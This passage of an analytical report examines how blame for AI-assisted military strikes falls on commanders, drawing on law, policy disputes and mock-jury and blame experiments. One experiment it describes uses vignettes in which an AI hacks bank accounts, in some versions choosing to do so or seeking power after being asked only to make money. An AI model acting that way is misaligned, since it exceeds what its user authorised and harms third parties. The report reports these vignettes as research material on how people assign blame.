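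*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a document more specific to a mission than a general approval. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later cannot decide. Before a mission, commanders would work through the system's likely decisions in simulation, slowed down if the weapon acts too fast for people to follow. They would then sign an "advance control directive" that authorises the system's future actions and assigns responsibility for them. This would give investigators a record of what the commander had understood and accepted. The medical comparison is a little too reassuring, though, because a commander, unlike a patient, would be signing for what happens to other people.

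### Logs of the options a commander rejected

Decision-support software can preserve evidence against the officer who uses it. Filler distinguishes traceability, a technical record of how a system produced its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. An AI system can record the information it used and the options it rejected, and Filler regards this record as the evidence needed to hold a commander to account.

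A program might list three ways to destroy a launcher parked near a clinic, with estimates of zero, two and nine civilian deaths, and the commander might choose the third because it is ten minutes faster. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law of war requires choosing the one least dangerous to civilians, and a duty to minimise civilian harm also applies to the choice of method. The software lets an investigator see the list, the choice, and perhaps that the commander had the page open for eleven seconds. Without it, the investigator might never have learned that there was a safer option. The commander may still have a good justification, such as that the launcher was about to fire.

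A log can also clear an officer. If the screen showed no clinic, the log is better proof of that than the officer's memory. But it cannot prove that the officer noticed or understood everything on the screen. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) expect digital logs to help investigators trace decisions to people and opaque algorithms to hinder them. They conclude that the net effect is poorly understood.

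The logs also record every recommendation an officer rejects, and a court may later hold a rejection against the officer. A cautious officer might therefore use the software less, or accept whatever it ranks first.

### When the manufacturer says its product is not ready

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to let the Pentagon use the company's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He did not oppose partly autonomous weapons or the military's use of Claude for intelligence analysis and planning.

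The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's policy of wanting suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments and their officers decide which lawful operations to conduct, and that a force depends on its software supplier's consent if the supplier can withhold a function in wartime. June's presidential memorandum therefore directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models.

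Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different rule. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagrees with the ruling and is considering further review. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets.

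For a commander, the reliability warning matters more than who wins the contract dispute. Crootof argues that contractors normally have every incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, so people should believe a contractor that publicly calls its own product unfit for a use. If an officer let Claude select and attack targets unsupervised and it killed civilians, the officer would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. Switching to a competitor might not remove the problem, because Amodei's warning covered frontier AI systems in general.

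But the warning was broad and gave no error rates, and a company may have reasons other than reliability for refusing a customer. If the Pentagon had thoroughly tested a later model in a narrow role, those results would be better evidence about that role than a statement from February. The warning also has little bearing on an officer who uses Claude to summarise documents and then checks the target independently. The officer may never have seen the warning, in which case it counts mainly against the officials who bought the system.

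### Why the manufacturer seldom pays

American law gives military contractors strong protection from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

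The last condition gives manufacturers a reason to issue warnings, because a company that tells the Pentagon about a weakness protects itself. If the Pentagon passes the warning on to the officer, the officer can no longer plead ignorance.

Courts are even less willing to hear claims that arise from combat. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that helped make the Aegis system, and a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. Crootof writes that taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects instead.

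The officer does not normally pay damages either, because federal law makes the government the defendant when its employees cause harm in the course of their duties. The officer can still be prosecuted, disciplined or relieved of command, and a software company does not face the last of these. The Pentagon can cancel the company's contract, but the failure may have many causes and the system may have few replacements. A developer could in principle face criminal charges, though Bo and colleagues find it unclear when a developer's work would amount to taking part in a war crime. If a superior wants to show quickly that someone has been held accountable for a disaster, the commander is the easiest person to remove.

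### The lawyer in the room

Additional Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An officer who consults a lawyer before a strike and follows the advice has good evidence of having taken care. But the advice depends on accurate facts. If the target file lists a school as a barracks, the lawyer may approve the attack because of the same error that led the commander to order it. A lawyer who has thirty seconds, as in the scenario from The Cove, can be named in the record but can't scrutinize the strike much.

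In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks. Their organisations carry out weapons reviews and train and supervise the lawyers who advise commanders, so the change could affect both protections. Commanders may now find it easier to get legal approval, but that approval could protect them less if a later investigator, particularly under another administration, suspects that the lawyer was afraid to refuse. There is no public evidence that the removals changed the advice on any particular strike.

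### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that armed forces must operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. This appears to rule out blaming the software, but it does not settle which person should be held responsible. Bo and colleagues point out that many people help to develop and use such a weapon, and that states have not agreed when the commander should bear all the responsibility.

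National and alliance policies are also vague. The Cove quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" and Britain's requirement of "appropriate human oversight". An officer in a coalition could meet one ally's standard for a strike and still have trouble explaining it to another.

An expert group has led the talks since 2017. Its task since 2023 has been to formulate elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments. Bo and colleagues report that several states have suggested prohibiting some types of autonomous weapon and regulating the rest.

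A future international agreement could require states to name the person responsible for each deployment, or to keep logs and share them with investigators. Either requirement would make it harder for a commander to blame a machine. Until governments reach such an agreement, an officer's protection will depend mainly on national rules and on whether the superior who later reads the officer's approval finds it convincing.

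## Mock-jury studies: the cost of overriding an AI recommendation

Once software has logged a recommendation, anyone who reviews a mistake can compare the recommendation with what the officer did. An officer who rejected good advice has to explain why they trusted their own judgment over a system their service had approved, while one who accepted bad advice can point to the testers who passed the system, the superiors who issued it, and any colleagues who would have accepted the advice too.

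Hay (2026), in *When AI is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, argues that army commanders who trust their own expertise and turn out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless, while those who follow an AI can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. Hay is a research psychologist who designs leadership training for the US Army, but he gives no example of an officer in either position. Most of the controlled experiments on this idea are about doctors, because American juries already decide what a reasonable doctor would have done.

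### Following or overriding, right or wrong

Suppose an officer and a targeting program disagree about 100 targets, and the officer is right about 60 of them. Superiors sanction the officer for 20% of the mistakes that come from following the program and 50% of those that come from overriding it. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Officer was right (60 targets) | Program was right (40 targets) |
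|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the program | 60 mistakes, 12 sanctions | No mistakes |
| Officer overrides the program | No mistakes | 40 mistakes, 20 sanctions |

An officer who always follows the program makes 20 more mistakes than one who always overrides it, but receives eight fewer sanctions. The officer therefore has a selfish reason to follow the program even though the officer's own judgement is better.

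More generally, let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the officer is right, *F* the chance of a sanction after wrongly following the program, and *O* the chance after wrongly overriding it. Following is personally safer for the officer when q × F < (1 − q) × O, or q < O / (O + F). Here the threshold is 0.5 / 0.7, so overriding is personally safer only if the officer is right in more than about 71% of disagreements.

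The argument that commanders will keep decisions they can explain depends on sanction *F* being larger than sanction *O*. With the opening model's figures (*F* = 50%, *O* = 30%), the break-even point falls to 38%, and a self-interested officer would override a program that was right three times out of five. The medical experiments help show which sanction is likely to be larger.

### The chemotherapy dose

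Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) set out the legal problem in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, before there was much case law on it. Courts generally protect doctors who follow the standard of care, which is what competent doctors normally do. A doctor who gives an unusual treatment because an AI recommended it loses that protection if the patient is harmed. They concluded that the safest way to use medical AI was as a "confirmatory tool", in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They disliked this result because an AI that is better than doctors could help in the cases where it disagrees with them. According to MedTech Dive, they also expected that AI might eventually become part of the standard of care.

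Their medical analysis closely resembles the argument about commanders, because in both, fear of liability makes the professional distrust the machine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this analysis on potential jurors. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an approved AI system. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and in every version the choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

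Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey in March 2020, 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. Higher ratings mean less blame:

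| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US laypeople, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

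In the 2020 study, jurors rated doctors 1.22 points higher for following the AI's recommendation, at either dose, and 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. Following the AI therefore raised ratings by nearly twice as much as following normal practice. Price and colleagues were right that standard care protects a doctor, but they did not foresee that a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice would be rated lower than one who gave the high dose on its advice.

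Tacconelli and colleagues replicated the pattern among Americans three years later, but the effects were much smaller, at 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 for the standard dose. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the technology became more common, but it apparently shrank between 2020 and 2023. The two samples may not be fully comparable, since the later study excluded nearly half of its American participants and the earlier one about a third.

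These ratings can't be converted into the chance of a sanction. The mock jurors didn't deliberate or hear expert witnesses, and even the worst-rated doctor scored close to the middle of the scale.

### The missed brain bleed

A 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein asked for something closer to a verdict. More than 1,300 people read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in another patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain scan:

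- When the story did not mention AI, 56% sided with the patient.
- When an AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did.
- When the AI had found the bleeding, nearly 75% did.

The share of mock jurors who found against the radiologist fell by only about six percentage points when the AI had made the same error, but rose by nearly 20 when the AI's recommendation on record was correct. The incentive to defer therefore came mainly from a high *O*, and much less from a low *F*.

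On these figures, a missed bleed is riskier for the radiologist, on average, with the AI than without it if the AI correctly flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds the radiologist still missed. But the AI could still lower the radiologist's total risk by preventing many of the misses.

Among participants who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling them how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that without such information, people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

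His team published a follow-up in March 2026, using the same brain scan. This time the AI always flagged the bleeding and the radiologist always disagreed. Some of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others read that the radiologist had looked both before and after. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist had looked twice. In the earlier experiment, about 53% sided with the patient when the story included no AI.

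A radiologist can apparently avoid most of the penalty for overriding the AI by forming an opinion before seeing its result. The experiment doesn't show whether jurors valued the independent opinion or just the extra reading. AJMC (2026) adds that it is not known whether reading twice helps when the AI also misses the problem.

A commander could do the same by recording their own judgment of the target before opening the program's recommendation, but this takes time, which the program is supposed to save.

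In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI because, if they do and are wrong, "this will be used against you". He thinks patients suffer as a result, through unnecessary scans and anxiety. An officer who wrongly accepts a recommendation to strike may kill a family, which is far worse than the unneeded test that usually results when a radiologist wrongly accepts a warning.

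### Judges who follow the recommendation

Mock-jury studies can show how much deferring to an AI recommendation protects a professional from blame, but not whether that protection changes what professionals do. Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from American bail hearings, where judges may face public anger if a defendant they release commits a crime.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The estimates were no better than before, so judges who used the algorithm only for information had no reason to change their decisions, but lenient decisions for those defendants rose by about 50%. The policy also required judges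 to consider the estimates, which some had probably ignored. After allowing for that, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

Albright suggests that judges who follow a recommendation share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, but Albright observed decisions and did not measure blame. Judges may instead have treated the recommendation as the state's policy. In another version of the abstract, Albright refers more cautiously to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

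Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra deference did little for public safety. An officer awaiting a promotion board similarly has a career at stake. But these judges were following cautious advice, and the result may not hold for advice to attack.

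### What counts as standard practice in a headquarters

The chemotherapy experiments all described the AI as approved and in routine use, so they provide little evidence about how jurors would judge a doctor who ignored an experimental one. AI use is becoming more routine in American headquarters as Maven spreads, but standard military practice also includes verifying the target. An officer who refuses a recommended target because nobody can verify it is in much the same position as the doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice. Americans in 2023 judged that doctor about as reasonable as one who accepted the AI's unusual dose. An officer who rejects a properly verified target on a hunch has departed from both the AI's recommendation and standard procedure, the combination that American jurors rated lowest.

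A service could therefore make overrides safer for its officers by specifying in its procedures when they should reject an AI recommendation. War on the Rocks (2026) similarly argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgement as an obligation or a hindrance.

Lawyers may also change what counts as reasonable. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for not deferring to a machine with better average results. The legal standard is what a human could reasonably understand and act on, and many of these systems are opaque. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* argues that AI is already changing the law on choosing targets, which has always been fairly vague. If so, a court might one day expect a reasonable commander to have consulted the software,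 and a commander who overrode it would have more to explain than now.

### Superiors instead of juries

Military writers discuss accountability for AI at length, but few ask what happens to an officer who overrides an AI recommendation. Hay does, but only in a few sentences. No officer is publicly known to have been disciplined for rejecting an AI's advice, so the military conclusions here rest on analogy.

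One difference from medicine is that the victims of a strike don't normally sue the commander. Jurors in a malpractice case decide whether an injured patient gets any money, and sympathy for the patient may make them harder on the doctor. An admiral considering whether to relieve an officer doesn't decide whether victims are compensated.

The German doctors are the best available stand-in for that admiral, because they were judging a member of their own profession. They rated the fictional doctor about two-thirds of a point higher than American laypeople did, but they favoured following the AI no less. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the doctors, like the laypeople, weighed both the AI's advice and standard care. But among the doctors, only whether the fictional doctor accepted or rejected the AI's advice had a statistically significant effect, so they may mainly have been rewarding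 deference to the AI. The sample was small and came from four university hospitals.

Those doctors also had no stake in the fictional hospital's software. A general who introduced a targeting program may resent officers who reject its advice and, to defend the program, may protect those who follow it. A general who distrusts the program might do the reverse.

Following a machine's recommendation may protect an officer less if superiors refuse to accept the machine as an excuse. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 American mock jurors initially assigned some of the fault for an accident to an AI system. When the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim and the AI's user. Military rules likewise do not allow a machine to be held guilty, so the officer could share the blame only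 with other people, such as the officials who approved the system.

Secrecy could hurt or help an officer who mistakenly overrides an AI recommendation. Bernstein's participants became more forgiving when they learned the AI's error rate, but a targeting program's error rate may be classified, or nobody may have measured it in the relevant conditions, so the officer might be unable to show that doubting the program was sensible. But secret logs also keep the mistake from reporters and politicians, and public pressure seems to have sped up discipline after some of the strikes on civilians.

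### "Strike" and "do not strike"

The medical experiments always include a harmed patient, but not every mistaken override in war leaves a visible victim.

| The program recommends | Officer overrides and is wrong | Officer overrides and is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | The enemy escapes, perhaps to attack later, and the log shows that the program had found them | Civilians stay alive, but there may be no proof that they were civilians |
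| Do not strike | Civilians die, and the log contains a warning | The enemy is destroyed, and the officer gets the credit |

The closest military parallel to a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning is an officer who attacks despite a "do not strike" flag. If superiors react as the mock jurors did, fear of blame would make officers reluctant to ignore the flag, which would protect civilians.

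The log might matter in a criminal trial. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness could make the Minab strike a crime, while JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* considers convictions unlikely. A warning about a specific building that an officer saw and dismissed would make recklessness easier to prove than the general warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed at Minab.

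Overriding a recommendation to strike is the harder case, and the medical studies are less useful for understanding it. Most mistaken refusals may never be discovered, which keeps *O* low, but it is just as hard to see that a refusal was correct. A superior who reviews the log may notice only that one officer refuses more targets than the others, which looks like slowness in a fast campaign.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how to calculate how far such penalties would shift a decision. They model a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option and incurs an extra personal penalty for going against a recommendation and being wrong. Their examples are judges and doctors, but the model also fits an officer deciding whether to strike.

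Suppose, again with invented numbers, that letting a real target escape counts as a loss of 1 and striking civilians as a loss of 9. Without a recommendation, the officer should strike only if the chance that the target is civilian is at most 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the program recommends a strike, and wrongly holding fire against its advice adds 2 to the officer's loss, the limit rises to (1 + 2) / (1 + 9 + 2), or 25%. If the program recommends holding fire, and wrongly striking against its advice adds 10, the limit drops to 1 / (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%.

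An officer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a building is a school would therefore hold fire without a recommendation but attack if the program recommended it. The 20% estimate already reflects anything the officer learned from the recommendation, so the program has changed only the officer's personal risk.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, would give officers fewer such decisions. In Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, he argues that last-minute overrides are the least reliable protection against error, because operators are rushed, stressed and no better informed than the system. He says senior leaders should decide in advance how many missed threats to accept to avoid harming civilians, and operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing. He would also hold engineers and procurement officials responsible according to how careless they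 had been. An officer who refused a single target would then be departing from the job as the service defined it, and would probably face worse consequences if the refusal was a mistake.

His argument is weakest when the officer does know something the system doesn't, such as that children have been seen going into the building. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this private knowledge goes unused when people are afraid to deviate from a recommendation. They suggest that designers issue a recommendation less often when people are reluctant to override it, and let the algorithm give none when it is unsure. For a borderline target, the officer would then have no logged recommendation to use as cover or be blamed for overriding.

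## Blame experiments: how observers divide blame between people and machines

Researchers outside medicine have asked a broader question than the mock-jury studies did, namely how much onlookers blame a person and a machine when both contribute to a death. Several of these experiments are set in a war, and some include a commander. Some results suggest that delegating raises *b*, the chance of a sanction after a wrongful strike, while others suggest that it lowers *b*, largely because the researchers compared the machine with different things.

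### Cause, blame and punishment

In a vignette experiment, each participant reads one version of a short story, chosen at random, and usually rates blame on a numbered scale. If the versions differ only in whether a human or an AI flew the aircraft, and one group blames the general more, the type of pilot is the likely reason.

The wording of the question matters because causing a death, deserving blame for it and deserving punishment are different things. A commander whose well-tested bomb veers off course has helped to cause the deaths but may deserve no blame. Someone may blame a program for a death but see no point in punishing it. The philosopher John Danaher calls the resulting problem a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for a serious harm and may pick an undeserving person if nobody deserves it. Making commanders strictly responsible for their machines would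 give people someone to punish, but in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, Danaher doubts that this would match what people think a commander deserves.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants about cause and blame separately. They also asked whether each party could have foreseen the harm, and how likely the harm would have been without that party. In one story, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame. They gave the user 82 for cause and 87 for blame. Measuring only causation would therefore have overstated how much participants blamed the AI.

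### A pilot, an AI and a general

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, and cancelling the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Many participants were uncomfortable judging a machine morally (28% for the AI and 49% for the drone). The others held the machines to the same standard as the pilot, and more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead.

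Participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was less clear for the machines. Malle and colleagues argue that a pilot who launches an approved strike can share the justification with superiors, whereas people are less inclined to see a machine as part of the chain of command. The differences were probably modest, since *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) summarises the blame as similar for a drone and a pilot who made the same choice. The result would still discourage a cautious officer, because even observers with no stake in the campaign blamed the pilot more for holding fire.

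Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked participants about the commander as well as the pilot. They adapted Sparrow's example of a machine that commits a war crime. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others read that it was an AI able to make its own decisions. After exclusions, 307 people remained: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

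| Question | Difference when the pilot was an AI |
|---|---|
| How wrong was the bombing? | None of statistical significance |
| How responsible is the pilot? | Lower by 0.89 standard deviations |
| How responsible is the general? | Higher by 0.65 standard deviations |
| How responsible are the two on average? | None of statistical significance |

If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread) means that about 68% of the time, a random participant who read about the AI would rate the general as more responsible than a random participant who read about the human pilot would. The effect on ratings of the general was similar in all three countries. Americans and Germans did not clearly hold him responsible for a human pilot's crime, but they did for the AI's.

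The average for the general and pilot together barely changed, so the responsibility that participants did not assign to the AI seems to have gone to the general. Similarly, in an earlier mock-jury study, jurors who learned that an AI could not bear fault often moved its share of the fault to the AI's user and the victim.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that handing a lethal decision to a machine exposes a commander to more blame. In the published version of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen write that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up in the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system. But their figures show the opposite for a general who sends an AI instead of a human. The claim holds only when the general who sent the AI is compared with the human pilot who dropped the bombs himself, whom participants held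 more responsible.

Both comparisons are relevant to real officers. To these participants, using the AI increases a general's responsibility if the alternative is sending a pilot, but reduces an officer's responsibility if the alternative is carrying out the attack in person.

The story is also unusual because its pilot deliberately kills people who are surrendering, whereas most of the failures people fear from autonomous weapons are mistakes, such as identifying a bus as a missile launcher.

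### Officers and operators after an accident

Dawtry and Callan tested a case closer to a mistake. In their scenario, a commanding officer on a raid tells a technical operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot. The robot fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a girl later dies of her wounds. Some of the 282 participants read about a robot with advanced sensors, target tracking and less need for human oversight, and the rest read about a simpler one.

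Participants blamed the sophisticated robot more than the simple one, at 3.53 against 2.95 on a seven-point scale. They blamed the officer far more than either robot, and about equally in both versions (5.02 and 5.03). The operator's scores, 4.73 and 4.90, differed too little to mean much. Participants who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer slightly less, with a correlation of −0.16, so a little blame may have shifted from the officer to the robot.

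A commander could conclude that upgrading the robot would not change the blame. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if a soldier had fired instead, because both versions involved a robot. With 282 people, it could also easily have missed a small effect on the blame placed on the officer.

Autonomy seems to shield operators from blame more than it shields officers. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. Participants blamed a drone operator less for mistaken civilian deaths as the machine became more autonomous. A likely explanation is that the operator had less to do with the decision. Participants were probably not excusing the operator for trusting a better machine, because autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought the system was.

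McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found the same for soldiers. Participants blamed a soldier who caused the harm personally more than one who had handed the duty to an autonomous robot. When the soldier was less involved, or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, participants shifted blame to the manufacturer and its executives. The pattern was the same whether they rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among the parties.

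Blame that shifts from a soldier to a manufacturer may not lead to legal liability, because military contractors are so hard to sue, but the soldier would still benefit from the shift.

### When the person could have stepped in

These soldiers and operators had handed the job to a machine, but many officers who work with AI share the job with it, as when a program proposes a target and a person approves it. The experiments closest to this arrangement are about cars.

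*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver who can take over. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course, and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian, and the second driver fails to intervene.

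When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by about 64 points on a 100-point scale. When both drivers had made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine, whether the human was the main driver or the backup. They also blamed a machine less if its partner was human. A machine that was the main driver received a blame rating of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, though it behaved the same way in both cases.

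The gap in blame between humans and machines was much smaller in some later studies. In the largest, with 2,000 people, it was under three points. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

An officer who approves a program's mistaken target is much like the backup driver who doesn't brake. An officer who attacks despite a correct "do not strike" flag resembles the backup driver who swerves, and mock jurors were likewise harshest on a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning. In both driving scenarios, participants put most of the blame on the human. This looks like Elish's moral crumple zone, although the human in these scenarios had a chance to prevent the death. The result compares blame for the human with blame for the machine, so it doesn't show whether the human would have been blamed even more when driving alone, which is what an officer deciding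 whether to use the machine would want to know.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such bias against humans. They ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

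The results may differ because the humans and machines in Meier and colleagues' study acted independently, while in Awad and colleagues' study one driver was supposed to watch the other. People may expect more of a human supervisor than of a machine supervisor. If so, formally assigning an officer to check an AI's recommendations would make the officer easier to blame, even if nobody gave the officer time to check them.

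### Swapping the roles

Carro and Lagnado tested whether people judge a human and an AI differently for doing exactly the same thing. They began with the story about hacking bank accounts and then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human followed them. The numbers are average blame ratings out of 100:

| Part played in the hacking | A human in this role | An AI in this role |
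|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the banks as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack banks after an order to make money | 94 | 74 |

In every role, participants blamed the human at least 20 points more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human and so less answerable for the same act. They also cite an experiment set in agriculture (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), in which participants blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

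Participants sometimes blamed the AI more than the human. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack banks, the AI scored 74 out of 100 for blame and the user scored 50, even though the user's request was innocent. Giving the AI more freedom barely changed the user's score, which was 49 when the AI decided by itself to seek power and hacked banks to pay for it.

The drop from 87 to 50 can't be credited to the machine alone, because the user's intention changed along with the machine's freedom. Only the user who scored 87 had ordered a crime. There is also no version in which one human asks another for money and the second robs a bank, so no one can tell whether the user would have escaped just as much blame if the thief had been human. The drop therefore doesn't establish that commanders should give their machines vague goals.

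Adding more parties to the story reduced the user's blame, at least when the user had asked only for money. Including a company that had released the AI without security testing lowered the user's blame but not the AI's. In another version, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's actions were unchanged, but their blame fell from 50 to 28.

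Targeting information can also pass through several agencies and programs, as at Minab. If people react to such a chain as they did to the two-part AI, they would put less blame on the officer who requested the targets than on one who relied on a single machine. But splitting the AI made almost no difference when the user had ordered the hacking outright.

### Whether an explanation helps

The argument from self-interest assumes that a commander suffers for relying on a system whose choices nobody can explain. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) partly tests this assumption in the first of three studies, which had 1,153 participants in total. Participants in the first study judged harmful decisions by AI systems, only some of which gave a simple explanation. The explanation did not change how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users.

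If the AI's stated reason was plainly discriminatory, such as a person's race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more. A targeting program that displayed "adult male near a suspect's house" as its reason might therefore hurt its commander's public standing more than one that displayed no reason.

This weakens the assumption that opacity by itself attracts blame. But Lima and colleagues tested explanations given by a machine, while step 3 of the argument concerns an officer's ability to justify a decision to a superior. They also mention an early study that found people blamed a machine's user less when the machine explained its mistake, so the evidence isn't uniform.

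In the later studies, participants' blame of users depended more on how harmful the decision seemed, and their blame of developers depended more on whether it seemed fair. Their blame of the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame an AI. A strike that kills children would seem extremely harmful, so an explanation would probably do little to protect the officer who used the system.

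### Punishment with real money

Participants lose nothing by giving a rating, and they may give a machine a high score simply because they are asked to rate it. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants could instead punish each other financially. The experiment ran at a German university in 2019, according to the 2021 preprint.

Each participant had up to five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to let that performance count or to delegate the task. Depending on the group, they could delegate to another participant or to an algorithm. The result affected a third person's pay, not the participant's own. That person then learned what had happened and could raise or cut the pay of the participant who made the choice.

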